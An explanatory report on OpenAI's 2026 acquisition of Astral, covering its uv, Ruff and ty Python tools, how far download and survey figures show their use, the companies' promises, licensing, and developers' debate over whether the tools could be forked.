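# Astral's open-source Python tools under OpenAI

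## Astral's Python tools and how many developers use them

Astral is a software company that makes tools for Python programmers. Three of the tools are free and open source, so anyone may read, change and share their code. uv installs code by other people that a program relies on, Ruff looks for mistakes and tidies the code's layout, and ty checks that a program handles its data consistently. On 19 March 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it would buy Astral and move its staff into the team that builds Codex. Codex is a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code, runs tools and checks the results with little step-by-step direction.

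The sale drew attention because many Python programmers had come to rely on these tools for everyday work. With uv, this happened within two years of its release.

### How Python programs use other people's code

Most programmers use code that other people have written. In Python, this code often comes in packages, which are bundles of reusable code that a program can import. Someone who wants to analyse a sales table, for example, will probably start with pandas, a package for working with tables. Once pandas is installed, the line `import pandas` makes its functions available to a program. Most people get packages from PyPI, the Python Package Index, a public site where anyone can upload their own.

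pandas is now a dependency of the program, meaning a package that the program needs in order to run. It has dependencies in turn, among them NumPy, which does fast arithmetic on large grids of numbers. So an installer has to work through a chain. It looks up which packages pandas needs and in which versions, repeats the search for each of those packages, and settles on a set of versions that satisfies every requirement at once. Then it downloads the files and copies them into a folder where Python looks for imports. The long-standing program for this job is pip, which volunteers maintain.

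The folder can hold only one version of pandas. If last year's project works only with version 1 and this year's needs version 2, installing version 2 breaks the older project. Programmers avoid this by giving each project a virtual environment, a separate folder that holds the project's own packages and Python interpreter (the program that runs Python code).

Python setup was notorious because each step, though not especially hard, tended to have its own tool. pip installed packages, while virtualenv, or the simpler venv that comes with Python, created environments. pyenv installed different versions of Python. pip-tools produced a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package a project uses so that a colleague can reproduce the installation. pipx installed command-line programs, and twine uploaded packages to PyPI. Poetry covered several of these jobs, and Conda, popular with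 data scientists, had its own package collections.

Programmers never agreed on one combination of tools. JetBrains, which makes the Python editor PyCharm, regularly surveys Python developers with the Python Software Foundation, the non-profit behind the language. In JetBrains' *Python Developers Survey 2024 Results*, 62% of respondents kept their projects apart with venv, 25% with virtualenv, 19% with Conda and 18% with Poetry, so some must have used more than one. Beginners had to choose between these tools, and a package installed in the wrong environment seemed to be missing. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*, illustrates the result with a cartoon from the web comic xkcd that shows a tangle of arrows between multiple copies of Python and pip on one laptop.

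Developers also used separate tools to check and format code. Flake8 and Pylint were common linters, which are programs that report likely errors and bad style in source code without running it. isort sorted the import lines, Black reformatted code in a standard style, and pyupgrade replaced outdated syntax. mypy and Pyright checked types, such as whether a value is a number or a piece of text. A careful team might run four or five of these on every change and keep separate settings for each.

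### uv, Ruff and ty

uv is a package and project manager: it installs packages, creates virtual environments, writes lockfiles and fetches whichever version of Python a project needs. Vervloesem (2026), in *Presto Python*, lists pip, pip-tools, pipx, Poetry, pyenv, twine and virtualenv among the tools that it replaces.

Ruff lints code and also formats it, rewriting its spacing and line breaks in a uniform style. According to Aylward's *Astral*, Ruff adopted rules from dozens of older tools, including Flake8, Pylint, isort and pyupgrade. Its formatter can replace Black.

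ty is a type checker: without running the code, it checks that a program uses each value in a way its kind allows, and it would report, for instance, a line that divides a customer's name by two. Astral's *High-performance Python tooling* presents it as an alternative to mypy, Pyright and Pylance.

Astral's programmers wrote all three in Rust, a language whose programs usually run far faster than Python's. Vervloesem says uv is typically 10 to 100 times as fast as pip, partly because uv keeps a copy of each package it downloads, so a second project that needs the same version can take it from the disk. Aylward gives the same range for Ruff compared with earlier linters, but is hardly neutral, as an employee of Accel, a venture-capital firm that invested in Astral. Users also reported that Ruff was fast. Timothy Crosley, who created isort, switched a project to Ruff and found it so fast that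 he could not believe it was working until it reported some deliberate errors.

Willison considers Ruff and ty popular but not "load-bearing" in the way that uv is. A program would still run without a linter such as Ruff, but if an installer such as uv stopped working, developers would have to move the project to another installer before they could set it up on a new machine.

### Charlie Marsh, Ruff and the investors

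Astral grew out of Charlie Marsh's frustration with slow Python tools. At an earlier employer he had worked on a large Python codebase, where, according to Aylward, code-checking tools took up an absurd amount of the team's time. Marsh wrote Ruff to find out whether such tools could be much faster, and released it in August 2022. By April 2023 it had more than a million downloads a month, according to Astral's launch post. Its users by then included the pandas and SciPy projects, the web framework FastAPI, and companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Netflix.

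The new company had three people and $4 million in seed funding, in a round led by Accel. Accel's Aylward had met Marsh in 2022, before there was a company to invest in. A few months later she came across Ruff while looking for new tools written in Rust, and booked a flight to New York. Other backers included Solomon Hykes of Docker and Guillermo Rauch of Vercel, two companies that sell to programmers. Marsh wrote at the time that the tools would stay free and open source and that Astral would make money from paid services built on them.

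Astral then raised two more rounds. Accel led the Series A soon after Ruff gained its formatter, and joined the board. uv came out in February 2024. Andreessen Horowitz, another venture-capital firm, led a Series B. Marsh named the leaders of both rounds in March 2026, when he thanked investors at the end of Astral's post about the sale. As far as Willison could tell, nobody had announced either round before; the only coverage that turned up was of the seed round. Neither Marsh's post nor Aylward's gives the amounts.

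By then some Python programmers had worried for years about who owned uv. Willison dates the concern to when uv began to spread, and he wrote about one of the discussions in September 2024. They were probably worried because venture funds buy shares to sell them later at a much higher price, and free tools bring in no revenue. A company in that position has to find something to charge for or find a buyer, or it may run out of money. Any of these could change how it treats the users of its free tools, who have no say in what it does.

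Armin Ronacher saw the risk but did not think it a reason to avoid Astral's tools. He had built Rye, an earlier tool for managing Python projects, which Astral took over and effectively merged into uv. In August 2024 he argued that even if Astral closed or did something dubious with its licences, Python programmers would be better off than before uv existed, because others could continue developing the published code. His argument leaves open who would pay for the full-time work that Marsh believed had made Ruff succeed.

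### What download counts measure

Marsh wrote in the sale announcement that uv, Ruff and ty had together reached "hundreds of millions of downloads per month". Willison cited a figure for uv alone of more than 126 million downloads in the month before the sale, from PyPI Stats, a public site that tallies downloads.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, says that "millions of Python developers" use Astral's tools (OpenAI, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires open-source Python tooling startup Astral* (2026) puts the number at "several million". Neither gives a source or a counting method.

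Nobody can work out the number of users from download counts, because most of the machines that download a popular developer tool are probably automated. Many software teams use continuous integration, a service that tests a project automatically whenever somebody changes the code. For each change, the service typically starts a blank machine, installs the tools and packages, runs the tests and deletes the machine. Two-thirds of Python developers regularly used such systems in late 2024, according to JetBrains.

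In a hypothetical team of five programmers, each person updates uv on their laptop once a month, which makes 5 downloads. Each also submits four changes a day on 20 working days, or 400 changes for the whole team. The team tests every change on three versions of Python, using a separate blank machine for each version, and each machine downloads uv from PyPI. That adds 1,200 downloads, bringing the month's total to 1,205, or 241 per person.

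If the team changes one setting so that the test service keeps a copy of uv between runs, the total could drop to little more than 5, even though the same five people use uv as much as before.

If all of uv's 126 million monthly downloads came from teams like the one in the example, uv would have about 523,000 users. If every user downloaded it once a month and no test machines existed, it would have 126 million. The actual number must be somewhere between, but the download count alone does not show where. OpenAI's claim of "millions" of users is compatible with the count. Two million users would average 63 downloads each per month, and five million would average about 25. Both averages are believable for people whose projects run automated tests, but this is weak evidence for OpenAI's claim because a wide range of user numbers would also fit.

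PyPI's download counts leave out some use. Programmers who install uv with Astral's standalone installer do not download it from PyPI. Some companies also keep internal copies of PyPI, and one download into such a copy can serve a whole company. In JetBrains' 2024 survey, 11% of respondents installed packages from these copies. These omissions lower the count and test machines raise it, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

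Download counts can still show over time whether a tool is spreading, provided that people's testing habits stay roughly the same. Coding agents may upset that condition, since an agent working on a disposable cloud machine may install its tools afresh for every task. Download counts also reflect how much automated processes rely on a tool. When a test machine downloads uv, some process needs it at that moment and might fail without it. In judging what would happen if uv's new owner neglected it, the 126 million downloads a month therefore matter as much as the number of programmers behind them.

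### What surveys add

Surveys count people, so they come closer to showing how many developers use the tools. The most recent survey with figures for both uv and Ruff covers only users of Django, a toolkit for building websites in Python. The Django Software Foundation ran it with the PyCharm team from May to July 2026 and kept 3,468 responses after filtering. In JetBrains' *Django Developers Survey 2026 Results* (2026), 43% of respondents managed their Python environments with uv. Only venv was more common, at 63%, while Poetry had 11% and pyenv 10%.

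Ruff also had 43%, in a separate question about tools for code quality and formatting, ahead of Black (25%), Pylint (18%) and Flake8 (17%). Among these respondents, Ruff had overtaken the tools it was designed to replace. uv had overtaken Poetry and pyenv but not Python's built-in environments.

These percentages are too rough for differences of a few points to mean much. Respondents volunteered through Django's website and social media accounts, and people who follow those channels probably try new tools sooner than people who do not. At least one question also produced evident errors. When asked which type checkers they used, 29% of respondents chose Ruff, which does not check types, and 12% chose ty, Astral's type checker. Perhaps some respondents confused Astral's products or thought the question was about code checking in general.

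The figures for Python programmers as a whole are older. JetBrains surveyed them in October and November 2024, when uv was about eight months old, and received more than 25,000 valid responses. It found that 11% used uv to isolate projects from one another and 12% used it to manage dependencies, while 74% managed dependencies with pip.

uv almost certainly grew a great deal between the two surveys, but they reached different people, so they don't establish that its share roughly quadrupled in under two years. A third of the Django respondents had 11 or more years of professional coding experience, compared with 17% in the 2024 survey, where 31% had less than one year. Many of the 2024 respondents also used Python for data analysis or machine learning, fields in which Conda has long had a following. Even that broader survey may have under-represented Conda users. A reader commenting at LWN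 (2025), a news site about Linux and free software, suspected that it did, because Conda users seldom visit PyPI and would not have seen the invitation there.

A newer survey of all Python programmers should settle some of this. The Python Software Foundation opened it in January 2026, earlier in the year than usual, so that the results could come out that same year (*Your Python. Your Voice. Join the Python Developers Survey 2026!*, 2026). No results seem to have appeared by early December.

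Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a larger survey of the whole profession. In the 2025 edition, uv was the most admired technology in its category, with 74% of respondents who had used it wanting to keep using it. Just 11% of respondents said they wanted to work with uv. Neither figure measures how many developers use it.

*The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (Stack Overflow, 2026) reports 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Python's share was 58%, level with SQL and HTML/CSS and behind only JavaScript at 62%. The summary of technology results covers programming languages and AI model providers but does not mention uv or Ruff.

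The best current figure for either tool is 43% of Django users who answered a survey. Estimating a worldwide total from it would require knowing how many Python programmers there are and how closely Django users resemble the rest. OpenAI's "millions" may well be right. The published evidence shows that uv and Ruff have become ordinary working tools for a large share of Python web developers, but it isn't enough to estimate how many people that is.

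## What OpenAI and Astral promised in March 2026

OpenAI and Astral announced the sale in separate posts on the same day. OpenAI's was an unsigned company statement, and Marsh wrote Astral's in the first person. Both companies made promises about the free tools, in slightly different words.

### What each company wrote

Near the top of its post, OpenAI wrote that it "plans to support Astral's open source products" after the deal closes. This is a statement of intention, which OpenAI could drop without breaking its word. Further down, it promised outright that "we'll continue to support these open source projects" while looking for ways to make them work better with Codex.

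Marsh used the firmer wording, writing in Astral's post that "OpenAI will continue supporting our open source tools after the deal closes" and that his team would "keep building in the open, alongside our community". Building in the open usually means that outsiders can watch the code change between releases and join the discussion. OpenAI did not promise this in its own post.

Neither company wrote that the tools would stay open source. Many readers assumed they would, and Knobloch's *Integration into Codex*, a report for the German technology site heise, stated it as a fact. This is a natural reading, since a team can hardly build in the open while hiding its code. But on an older page about the company, Astral wrote both "We build in the open" and "Our tools are open source and permissively licensed", and only the first sentence has a counterpart in Marsh's announcement. The omission may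 mean nothing. Astral's homepage, *Next-gen Python tooling*, still described the tools as "open-source and permissively licensed" in October 2026.

OpenAI was more explicit in November 2026, when it agreed to buy Pierre Computer Company, which makes tools for browsing and reviewing code. Newsroom America's *OpenAI to Acquire Pierre Computer Company* (2026) reports that Pierre's open-source projects "will remain open-source" and that OpenAI will keep contributing to them. Customers of Pierre's paid storage service also learned that they could keep using it after closing. In March, neither OpenAI nor Astral had mentioned Astral's own paid product, the package registry pyx.

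"Support" is also vague. It could mean one engineer fixing security holes in uv or the whole team adding features every week. Neither company said how many people would work on the tools or for how long. They also set up nothing that would give outsiders a say, such as a foundation or a steering committee with members from other companies. OpenAI could have done so, since according to Willison it was moving another open-source project, OpenClaw, to a foundation at about that time, after hiring its creator. The posts are public statements, not contracts with users, so a programmer could hardly hold OpenAI to them in court.

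The most specific promise came from Douglas Creager, an Astral employee, on the programmers' discussion site Hacker News. In a comment that Willison quotes, he said the team was committed to maintaining the tools with the same effort and care as before. But he limited this to "right now", adding that "no one can guarantee" how motives and decisions might change years later. He pointed to the licences, which would let other people continue developing the code if that happened.

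### Why OpenAI wanted the company

OpenAI gave its plans for Codex as the reason for the purchase. Codex had more than 2 million weekly users in March, three times as many as at the start of the year, and usage had grown fivefold over the same period. OpenAI did not define usage, but these figures imply that usage per user rose by about two-thirds.

OpenAI wanted its Codex agent to write code, plan changes, run tools, verify the results and maintain software over time. It said Astral's tools "sit directly in that workflow".

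Suppose someone asks a coding agent to show prices in euros on a shop's website. The agent writes a function that converts a price and uses uv to install a package that looks up exchange rates. It then runs ty, which reports that the website passes the price to the function as text, although the function needs a number. The agent fixes the mistake, runs ty again, and then runs Ruff and the project's tests. A language model can write code that looks right but fails, so an agent benefits from a check that doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

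Speed matters more when an agent runs the checks than when a person does, because an agent may repeat a check many times in one task. If it runs a 30-second check 20 times, the user waits ten minutes for the checks alone. With a one-second check, the wait is 20 seconds.

OpenAI did not have to buy Astral to do any of this, since the tools were free for anyone to use, including in Codex. Willison thought that fast linting and type checking could improve the code that agents write. He was not convinced that building the tools into Codex would work much better than telling it when to run them, though he said he might lack imagination.

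OpenAI had to buy Astral to get its developers and control over the tools' future development. That control includes the assurance that somebody will keep maintaining the tools. Willison saw this assurance as the main reason Anthropic made a similar purchase of Bun, a JavaScript tool its coding agent couldn't run without.

Willison expected that OpenAI wanted both the products and the engineers. The terminal version of Codex is written in Rust, and he ranked Astral's staff among the best Rust programmers in the industry. One of them, known online as BurntSushi, wrote the popular search tool ripgrep, and Willison suggested that this hire alone might justify the price, which neither company disclosed.

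Sottiaux, the head of Codex, later explained why his team had chosen Rust when AI models were much worse at writing it than Python. *Codex主管Tibo*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, quotes him as saying that an agent's core has to be robust, secure and efficient. A team with that view would have plenty of work for Astral's programmers besides Python tools.

This is the main risk for users. Astral had about 16 developers, judging by the yearly donations budget it set before the sale, which was $44,000, or about $2,700 per developer. If OpenAI moved ten of them to Codex, it could still truthfully say that it supported uv. Willison knew from experience that a company can buy a product together with its staff and later keep only the staff. Marsh's post also left room for other work. He wrote that his team would continue building the tools but would also "expand our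 reach to think more broadly about the future of software development".

So far the team has kept releasing new work. In October, Sklenka (2026) announced an experimental link between uv and ty in *Bringing uv and ty together*, and ty reached version 1.0 on 1 December. Outsiders can't tell from either release how many of the developers still work on the tools full time.

### What the licences already secure

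The licences already give users rights in the code that Astral has released, so users do not depend entirely on promises. Astral's *License* lets each user choose between the Apache License 2.0 and the MIT License for uv.

The evidence for Ruff and ty is weaker. The website CraftRigs lists all three tools as MIT-licensed, but it is a careless source. It omits the Apache option for uv, and it called OpenAI the tools' owner within about a week of the announcement, when the sale had probably not closed. Still, MIT is a permissive licence, so the claim is at least consistent with Astral's own description of its tools.

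Both licences let anyone use, copy, change and sell the code if they keep the copyright and licence notices. The Apache licence's copyright grant is explicitly perpetual and irrevocable. The licence also grants rights to any patents that contributors hold on their contributions, but users lose those rights if they sue over the software for patent infringement. The MIT licence is only a few sentences long and does not mention revocation. Programmers and companies generally treat it as permanent too, but a cautious company that uses uv can choose Apache for its explicitly irrevocable grant.

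These rights apply to each released version. If OpenAI decided to charge companies for the next version of uv, a bank that had the last free version could keep running it indefinitely. It could also fix bugs in its copy and share the result with other banks. But it would have no right to the new version's code, and somebody outside OpenAI would have to update the old version when Python or PyPI changed.

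Who owns the copyright also matters, because many people have written parts of uv. Around the time of the sale, Ecosyste.ms, a site that collects data on open-source projects, counted 511 code contributors. Astral had about 16 developers, so most of the contributors must have been outsiders.

Some companies ask outside contributors to sign an agreement before accepting their work. Google's *How to contribute* requires one for a project Google runs. Contributors keep their copyright and give Google permission to use and redistribute their work. Other organisations have asked contributors to hand over the copyright.

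Astral's terms for uv do neither. Unless contributors state otherwise, their code is covered by the same two licences, "without any additional terms or conditions". Astral's *Contributing* guide for uv doesn't require anyone to sign an agreement either. Outsiders therefore keep the copyright in their code, and OpenAI would not acquire it by buying Astral.

That is a weak safeguard against OpenAI closing the code. It would be strong under a licence such as the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a changed version to share its source code on the same terms. A company that wanted to close a GPL project would need permission from every contributor whose code it kept. The MIT and Apache licences have no such requirement, so OpenAI or any of its competitors could put all 511 people's code into a closed product without asking them, as long as it kept the notices.

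The owner also has powers that don't come from copyright. Only members of the Astral team can publish an official release of uv. They also decide which features go in and, according to the guide, will almost always immediately close a proposed feature that nobody discussed beforehand. This policy is common, and sensible for a small team that has to maintain whatever it accepts. If OpenAI wanted uv to favour Codex in some way, though, outsiders could object but could not stop the release. The licences do not oblige the owner to fix bugs or publish future work. The Apache licence also gives no right to use the project's trademarks, so people who continued the code on their own would probably need another name for it.

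OpenAI may avoid unpopular changes because others could easily undo them. Codex is also open source, and it works with other companies' AI models. Sottiaux said that if it didn't, anyone could copy the code, add ten lines to support those models, and draw users away. The same reasoning applies to a small restriction in uv, which a competitor could remove in an afternoon. Being able to copy the code would not help much if OpenAI stopped working on uv.

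### Whether the deal has closed

In March OpenAI said the sale was subject to "customary closing conditions", including regulatory approval, and that the companies would remain separate until the deal closed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Acquire Startup Astral, Expanding Push Into Coding* (2026) reported that it had not yet closed. Neither company appears to have published a closing date since.

The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that the deal is still pending. Private companies often complete a purchase without announcing it, and regulators may not announce it either. In the United States, companies planning a large enough merger must notify the government's two competition agencies and then wait. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the agencies can end the wait early in individual cases and must then publish a notice that they did so. If they raise no objection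 and the waiting period runs out, the companies can close the deal without any such notice.

The available evidence comes from Astral's own website, and it is mixed. In late October 2026, a banner on the homepage still read "Astral to join OpenAI as part of the Codex team", and the copyright line named Astral Software Inc. In the October post about uv and ty, Sklenka introduced the team with "At Astral, we build". If Astral had been part of OpenAI for months, it might have updated the banner, but it might also have kept its well-known name and forgotten about the banner.

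The best sign that the sale has gone through comes from *ty 1.0*, which Marsh (2026) wrote on 1 December. Marsh described what happened when programmers moved OpenAI's code to ty "internally", a word a supplier would hardly use about a customer. The deal had probably closed by then, and could have closed at almost any time since the spring. Marsh also wrote that ty was now the default type checker at OpenAI, but this would prove little on its own, because a company can use a supplier's tools without owning the supplier. The Codex app, for example, already ran on two of Pierre's code libraries when OpenAI announced that it was buying Pierre.

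### Sponsorship for other maintainers

Astral's tools rely on code that other people maintain, often in their spare time. While it was independent, Astral ran a fund for some of these maintainers. It pledged $26,000 for the first year and gave more than $31,000, of which $21,345 went to 32 projects and $10,000 to the foundations behind Python and Rust. It also made a one-time donation of $38,500 towards a Rust program for unpacking compressed files, bringing the total to about $70,000.

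The $44,000 budget for the second year consisted of $27,000 for projects and their maintainers and $17,000 for language foundations. Astral named 38 recipients for the $27,000, an average of about $700 each. A project could qualify if Astral's tools depended on it, if it had inspired them, or if it was fundamental to Python or Rust. The recipients therefore included several maintainers of tools that Astral was replacing, including Flake8, Pylint, Black and pip.

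A larger pledge reportedly followed in June 2026, of more than $160,000 to sponsor maintainers of projects that the tools depend on. There seems to be no available statement from Marsh or OpenAI giving the details, so it is unclear who is paying, over what period and to whom. If the money is for a single year, it is more than three and a half times what Astral had budgeted on its own. The total is roughly what one experienced programmer in the United States earns in a year.

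## How Python developers reacted, and whether they could fork the tools

Python programmers were arguing about the sale within hours. The largest discussion was on Hacker News, where ibraheemdev's post *Astral to Join OpenAI*, which linked to Marsh's announcement, got more than 1,400 votes in a few days. Others discussed it in *OpenAI to acquire Astral*, a thread on the Python project's forum, discuss.python.org. Readers of Lobsters, a smaller site for programmers, debated Willison's post.

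These threads show which arguments people made, but not what most developers think. People with strong feelings are more likely to post, and a few people can write most of the comments. As a rough check, 43% in the survey of Django users were using uv in the months after the announcement. Those developers had evidently not abandoned it in large numbers, though people often keep using a tool whose owner they dislike.

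### Objections to the sale

Some objections would have applied to almost any buyer. On the Python forum, one participant doubted that so much Python work should depend on companies that anyone with enough money can buy. On Hacker News, dahlia, who maintains an open-source project with a grant from Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, blamed the way startups pay for free software. dahlia argued that programmers already depend on the tool by the time investors want their money back, and the founders can then sell and leave those programmers with the consequences. dahlia preferred public grants, but admitted that they are slow and small, and that South Korea, where dahlia lives, offers almost none.

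Another commenter, alexchantavy, replied that users face a similar risk when a volunteer burns out or moves on. Investors' money had also let very good programmers work on uv full-time, which public grants rarely do. The reply explains why so many people accepted the risk dahlia described, though it does not remove that risk.

Some developers worried more specifically about OpenAI's finances. hijodelsol cited reports that the company was spending about $2.50 for every dollar of revenue, and thought this made it a poor foundation for tools that many scientists had adopted. PaulHoule contrasted OpenAI with Microsoft, which has been in business since 1975 and had looked after the code-hosting site GitHub reasonably well. OutOfHere predicted that Astral's staff would stop working on Python tools as soon as OpenAI ran short of cash, which is plausible because the tools earn nothing.

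Other people objected to OpenAI on ethical grounds, which maintaining the tools well would not address. Bite Code's *OpenAI bought Astral, will I keep using uv?*, a blog post in favour of staying with uv, lists OpenAI's move from non-profit to private corporation and its recent deal with the military as common complaints. A commenter on Hacker News also brought up its work for the Pentagon, and a participant on the Python forum thought the defence connection might cause trouble for users in the European Union. On Lobsters, a programmer who had written much of the code that tests Ruff with random input to find crashes found OpenAI "repulsive", but was still happy that the work had helped people.

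Some developers also feared what OpenAI might do to the software. In *Astral to Join OpenAI*, Fiveplus estimated that such commitments to open source last about 18 months before the program starts collecting intrusive data about its users. huksley made up a command for installing a package with uv in which the user first has to switch off an AI agent and its hints. heavyset_go did not want OpenAI touching the builds of Python that uv installs, and Willison feared that OpenAI might use uv as leverage against Anthropic.

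### Reasons to welcome it

People who welcomed the sale mostly expected it to fund work on the tools. In the *OpenAI to acquire Astral* thread, one participant had long wondered how Astral would keep paying its developers, and recalled that Textualize, another startup that made Python tools, had failed. They hoped the sale would turn out like Microsoft's purchase of GitHub, which had gone well.

Another forum member compared Astral's work with a project to speed up Python itself, which Microsoft funded for a while and then shut down. Python kept the improvements, so the member saw no need to be angry when the funding ended. By this reasoning, Python has already gained lasting benefits from uv and anything OpenAI adds is a bonus, though that is little comfort to a team that needs uv to work next year.

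Many people assumed that Astral had sold because it was running out of money. throwaway63467 wrote on Hacker News that the company had burned through its investors' cash and needed a buyer. woodruffw, who identified himself as an Astral employee, replied that it had not. Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Can you trust uv long-term?* still says the deal was commonly read as a sign that the team was nearly out of money. woodruffw's denial is better evidence, but it doesn't show how long the money would have lasted or whether Astral could ever have made a profit.

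OpenAI may also have its own reasons to look after the tools. In the Talk Python podcast interview *Astral joins OpenAI* (2026), Marsh said that OpenAI writes a lot of Python and Rust and uses Astral's tools heavily, so its own programmers notice when something breaks. On Hacker News, dcre argued that OpenAI earns much of its revenue from developers and had little to gain by annoying them. throwaway5752 replied that OpenAI's value depends on replacing developers, which gives it the opposite incentive. Even if that is true in the long run, OpenAI needs working Python tools in the meantime.

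Many commenters trusted the people at Astral more than their new employer. Willison liked the team and was optimistic that it would maintain the projects well, but noted that OpenAI had little record of buying and maintaining open-source software. A forum participant worried mainly about Astral's staff, who now had to work for a larger and more controversial company under public pressure.

Marsh gave his fullest response to the criticism in the same interview, recorded on 2 June. He and his team had joined OpenAI about a month earlier, which suggests the deal closed around the start of May. The mixed reaction reminded him of the response when he first turned Ruff into a company. He didn't expect to persuade sceptics with words and asked them to judge what the team did over time. He had checked the release data and found that the rate of releases stayed about the same before, during and after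 the sale. He also thought the team might publish more open-source code at OpenAI than it would have at Astral, because it no longer had to build a business around its work.

The team had also listed what it wanted to be able to say about the tools a year later, and the first item was that they were still open source. This is more explicit than anything in the March announcements, but it is the team's own goal, and OpenAI has not promised it.

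The Python Software Foundation does not appear to have commented publicly on the sale. In 2024, Armin Ronacher wrote that investors' money could create challenges for Python's community, and that the foundation and the core Python project ought to consider this (quoted in Willison, 2024).

### How many people could maintain a fork

When people predicted that OpenAI would ruin uv, others replied that anyone could fork it, meaning copy the code and continue it as a separate project. Ronacher made the best-known version of this argument in the same 2024 passage, calling uv "very forkable and maintainable" even "in the worst possible future". His opinion carries weight because he had built Rye and read uv's code. On the day of the announcement, Astral's Douglas Creager described the worst case as "fork and move on" rather than "software disappears forever".

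The licences allow forking, but someone would have to do the work. A participant on the Python forum tried to estimate how many people might do it by counting contributors to uv. GitHub listed 536, but many had submitted only one change, and some had not written any Rust. Only 57 accounts had made five or more commits (recorded changes to a project). Two of these were bots, one was Anthropic's AI model Claude, and nine belonged to publicly listed members of Astral. That left 45 people, which the participant considered a generous upper limit.

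Someone else had started from the same 536 contributors, subtracted only the bots and Astral's staff, and concluded that there were plenty of potential maintainers. In reply, another participant asked how many projects people had contributed to just once, and how many of those they would consider taking over. The objection is fair, because someone who once corrected a spelling mistake in uv's manual is unlikely to become a maintainer.

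But 45 isn't an upper limit either, because a company could hire programmers who have never worked on uv. Astral's own developers could also leave OpenAI and continue the project elsewhere, as JoshTriplett pointed out on Hacker News with the example of Hudson, a tool for automated testing. After Oracle acquired Hudson, its main developers continued it under the name Jenkins, and most users followed them. Astral built three tools with about 16 developers, so five people, or one in nine of the 45, might be enough to keep one tool working.

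Few people have said they would fork the tools themselves. On Hacker News, selectnull noticed many comments saying that somebody should fork uv, but none saying "I will fork it". zem, who works on Python tools, offered to help maintain a community version of Ruff if it ever became necessary. When asked directly, a Python forum participant who was confident about forking said they had copied the code but had not yet worked out how to build uv from it. They would do serious work on it only for private purposes, and might not publish the result.

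### What the work would involve

Some commenters wondered whether a fork would need much work. A Lobsters reader considered uv and Ruff almost finished and expected them to stay useful for a long time without changes. Bite Code thought uv could last five years with little or no modification.

Others replied that Python itself keeps changing. When a new version of Python adds syntax, an old copy of Ruff may report valid code as an error. An old copy of uv would probably stay usable for longer, but its maintainers would still have to follow new packaging standards and fix security holes. One forum participant had used an old version of uv for a few months without trouble and wanted only security fixes, and another asked what this person would do in five years.

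Language is another obstacle to a fork, since uv is 98.3% Rust and the people who know Python packaging best mostly write Python. One forum participant said a fork would absolutely need fluent Rust developers. Another thought experienced programmers could learn as they went, because Rust's compiler rejects many mistakes before a program runs. That may be good enough for small repairs, but it would be risky for changes to the code that selects compatible package versions, because the compiler can't check whether the selection is correct.

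The handbook separates keeping uv working from developing it as fast as Astral does. Astral released a new version roughly every two weeks, and matching that would take a substantial engineering team. Bug fixes, security patches and support for new Python versions are a much smaller job, which the handbook describes as manageable for "a handful of paid maintainers or a corporate sponsor". If a handful means five experienced American programmers earning about $160,000 each, their pay would total about $800,000 a year. Volunteers could not easily raise that, but many large companies that use uv could afford it.

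On Hacker News, asa400 argued that leading a project and deciding what it should do are at least as hard as writing the code, and that many forks fail because they lack such leadership. The handbook adds that Astral's developers have working relationships with the people who run PyPI and write Python's packaging standards, which a new team would have to build from scratch. hatefulheart pointed to the automated systems that Astral runs to produce builds of Python. uv's users also depend on these systems, which a copy of uv's code does not include.

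One forum participant rejected the reassurance that developers could fork the tools, arguing that if forking were a meaningful option, OpenAI would have forked uv, Ruff and ty instead of buying Astral. The argument has some merit, since a fork would have given OpenAI neither Astral's developers nor control of the original projects. But OpenAI wanted a team to develop new things quickly, so its decision is little evidence of whether a smaller group could keep uv running.

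AI could make a fork either easier or harder to maintain. Several commenters on Hacker News expected language models to do much of the work, which would help a small team. On Lobsters, one reader feared that Astral would start using coding agents heavily under OpenAI and add so much code that outsiders could no longer manage it. The fork's maintainers would then have to pay for AI help too, perhaps from OpenAI, or spend a long time simplifying the code they inherited. Another reader quoted Marsh's reply to such fears on the chat service Discord: "No AI Slop on my watch".

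Marsh's experience suggests that AI would help a fork less than people hope. He told Talk Python that a contributor can now produce a plausible change with almost no effort, but his team still needs about an hour to read and understand it. A fork's maintainers would have the same reviewing to do with fewer people, unless they accepted changes that nobody had checked.

A Lobsters reader suggested starting a fork immediately so that it wouldn't fall behind. Its maintainers could copy each of Astral's releases and learn the code while the work was still easy. Someone replied that the same people could contribute to uv instead, which would also increase the number of outsiders who know it. This seems the better use of their time while Astral still accepts outside work, though they would not learn how to build and release uv on their own.

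### Forks that lasted and forks that failed

People who were optimistic about forking pointed to earlier forks. On the Python forum, one participant named OpenTofu, a fork of the cloud-setup tool Terraform, and pygame-ce, a fork of a package for writing games. Lobsters readers added LibreOffice, forked from OpenOffice; the database MariaDB, forked from MySQL; and Valkey, forked from the data store Redis. The reader who listed most of these wondered whether people remember only the successes. Others then mentioned libav, a fork of the video software FFmpeg that did not last, and a fork of the audio editor Audacity.

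Most of the successful forks had a backer with a strong reason to pay for them. A Lobsters reader made this point about Valkey and about OpenSearch, a fork of the search program Elasticsearch. Cloud companies made a lot of money selling the original programs as a service, which made it worth funding replacements when the owners changed the licences. Nobody sells uv this way, so the reader doubted that cloud companies would spend anything on a fork unless OpenAI began charging them.

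Another reader was more hopeful, because so many businesses rely on uv that some would surely pay if OpenAI broke it. Each business, though, would prefer that somebody else paid. A sudden shock, such as a new licence fee, might lead them to act together, as it did for Valkey. A slow decline in uv's quality probably would not, because there would be no particular day when a company had to act.

pygame-ce is a more useful comparison for volunteers, because it has survived without a large company behind it. But several of pygame's own developers started it, and they already knew the code. The people who know uv best work for OpenAI. A volunteer fork would therefore have better prospects if some of them left, and Marsh's team has given no sign that it wants to.

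### Proposals for a foundation

Several people wanted a neutral organisation to look after uv, with or without a fork. On Hacker News, aanet asked whether Astral's team could put uv in a separate foundation, and JoshTriplett hoped any fork would belong to a foundation rather than a company. hijodelsol said Astral could have joined a body such as the Linux Foundation, which tries not to depend on any single donor. A Lobsters reader wanted the Python Software Foundation to adopt uv and make it the default tool for Python.

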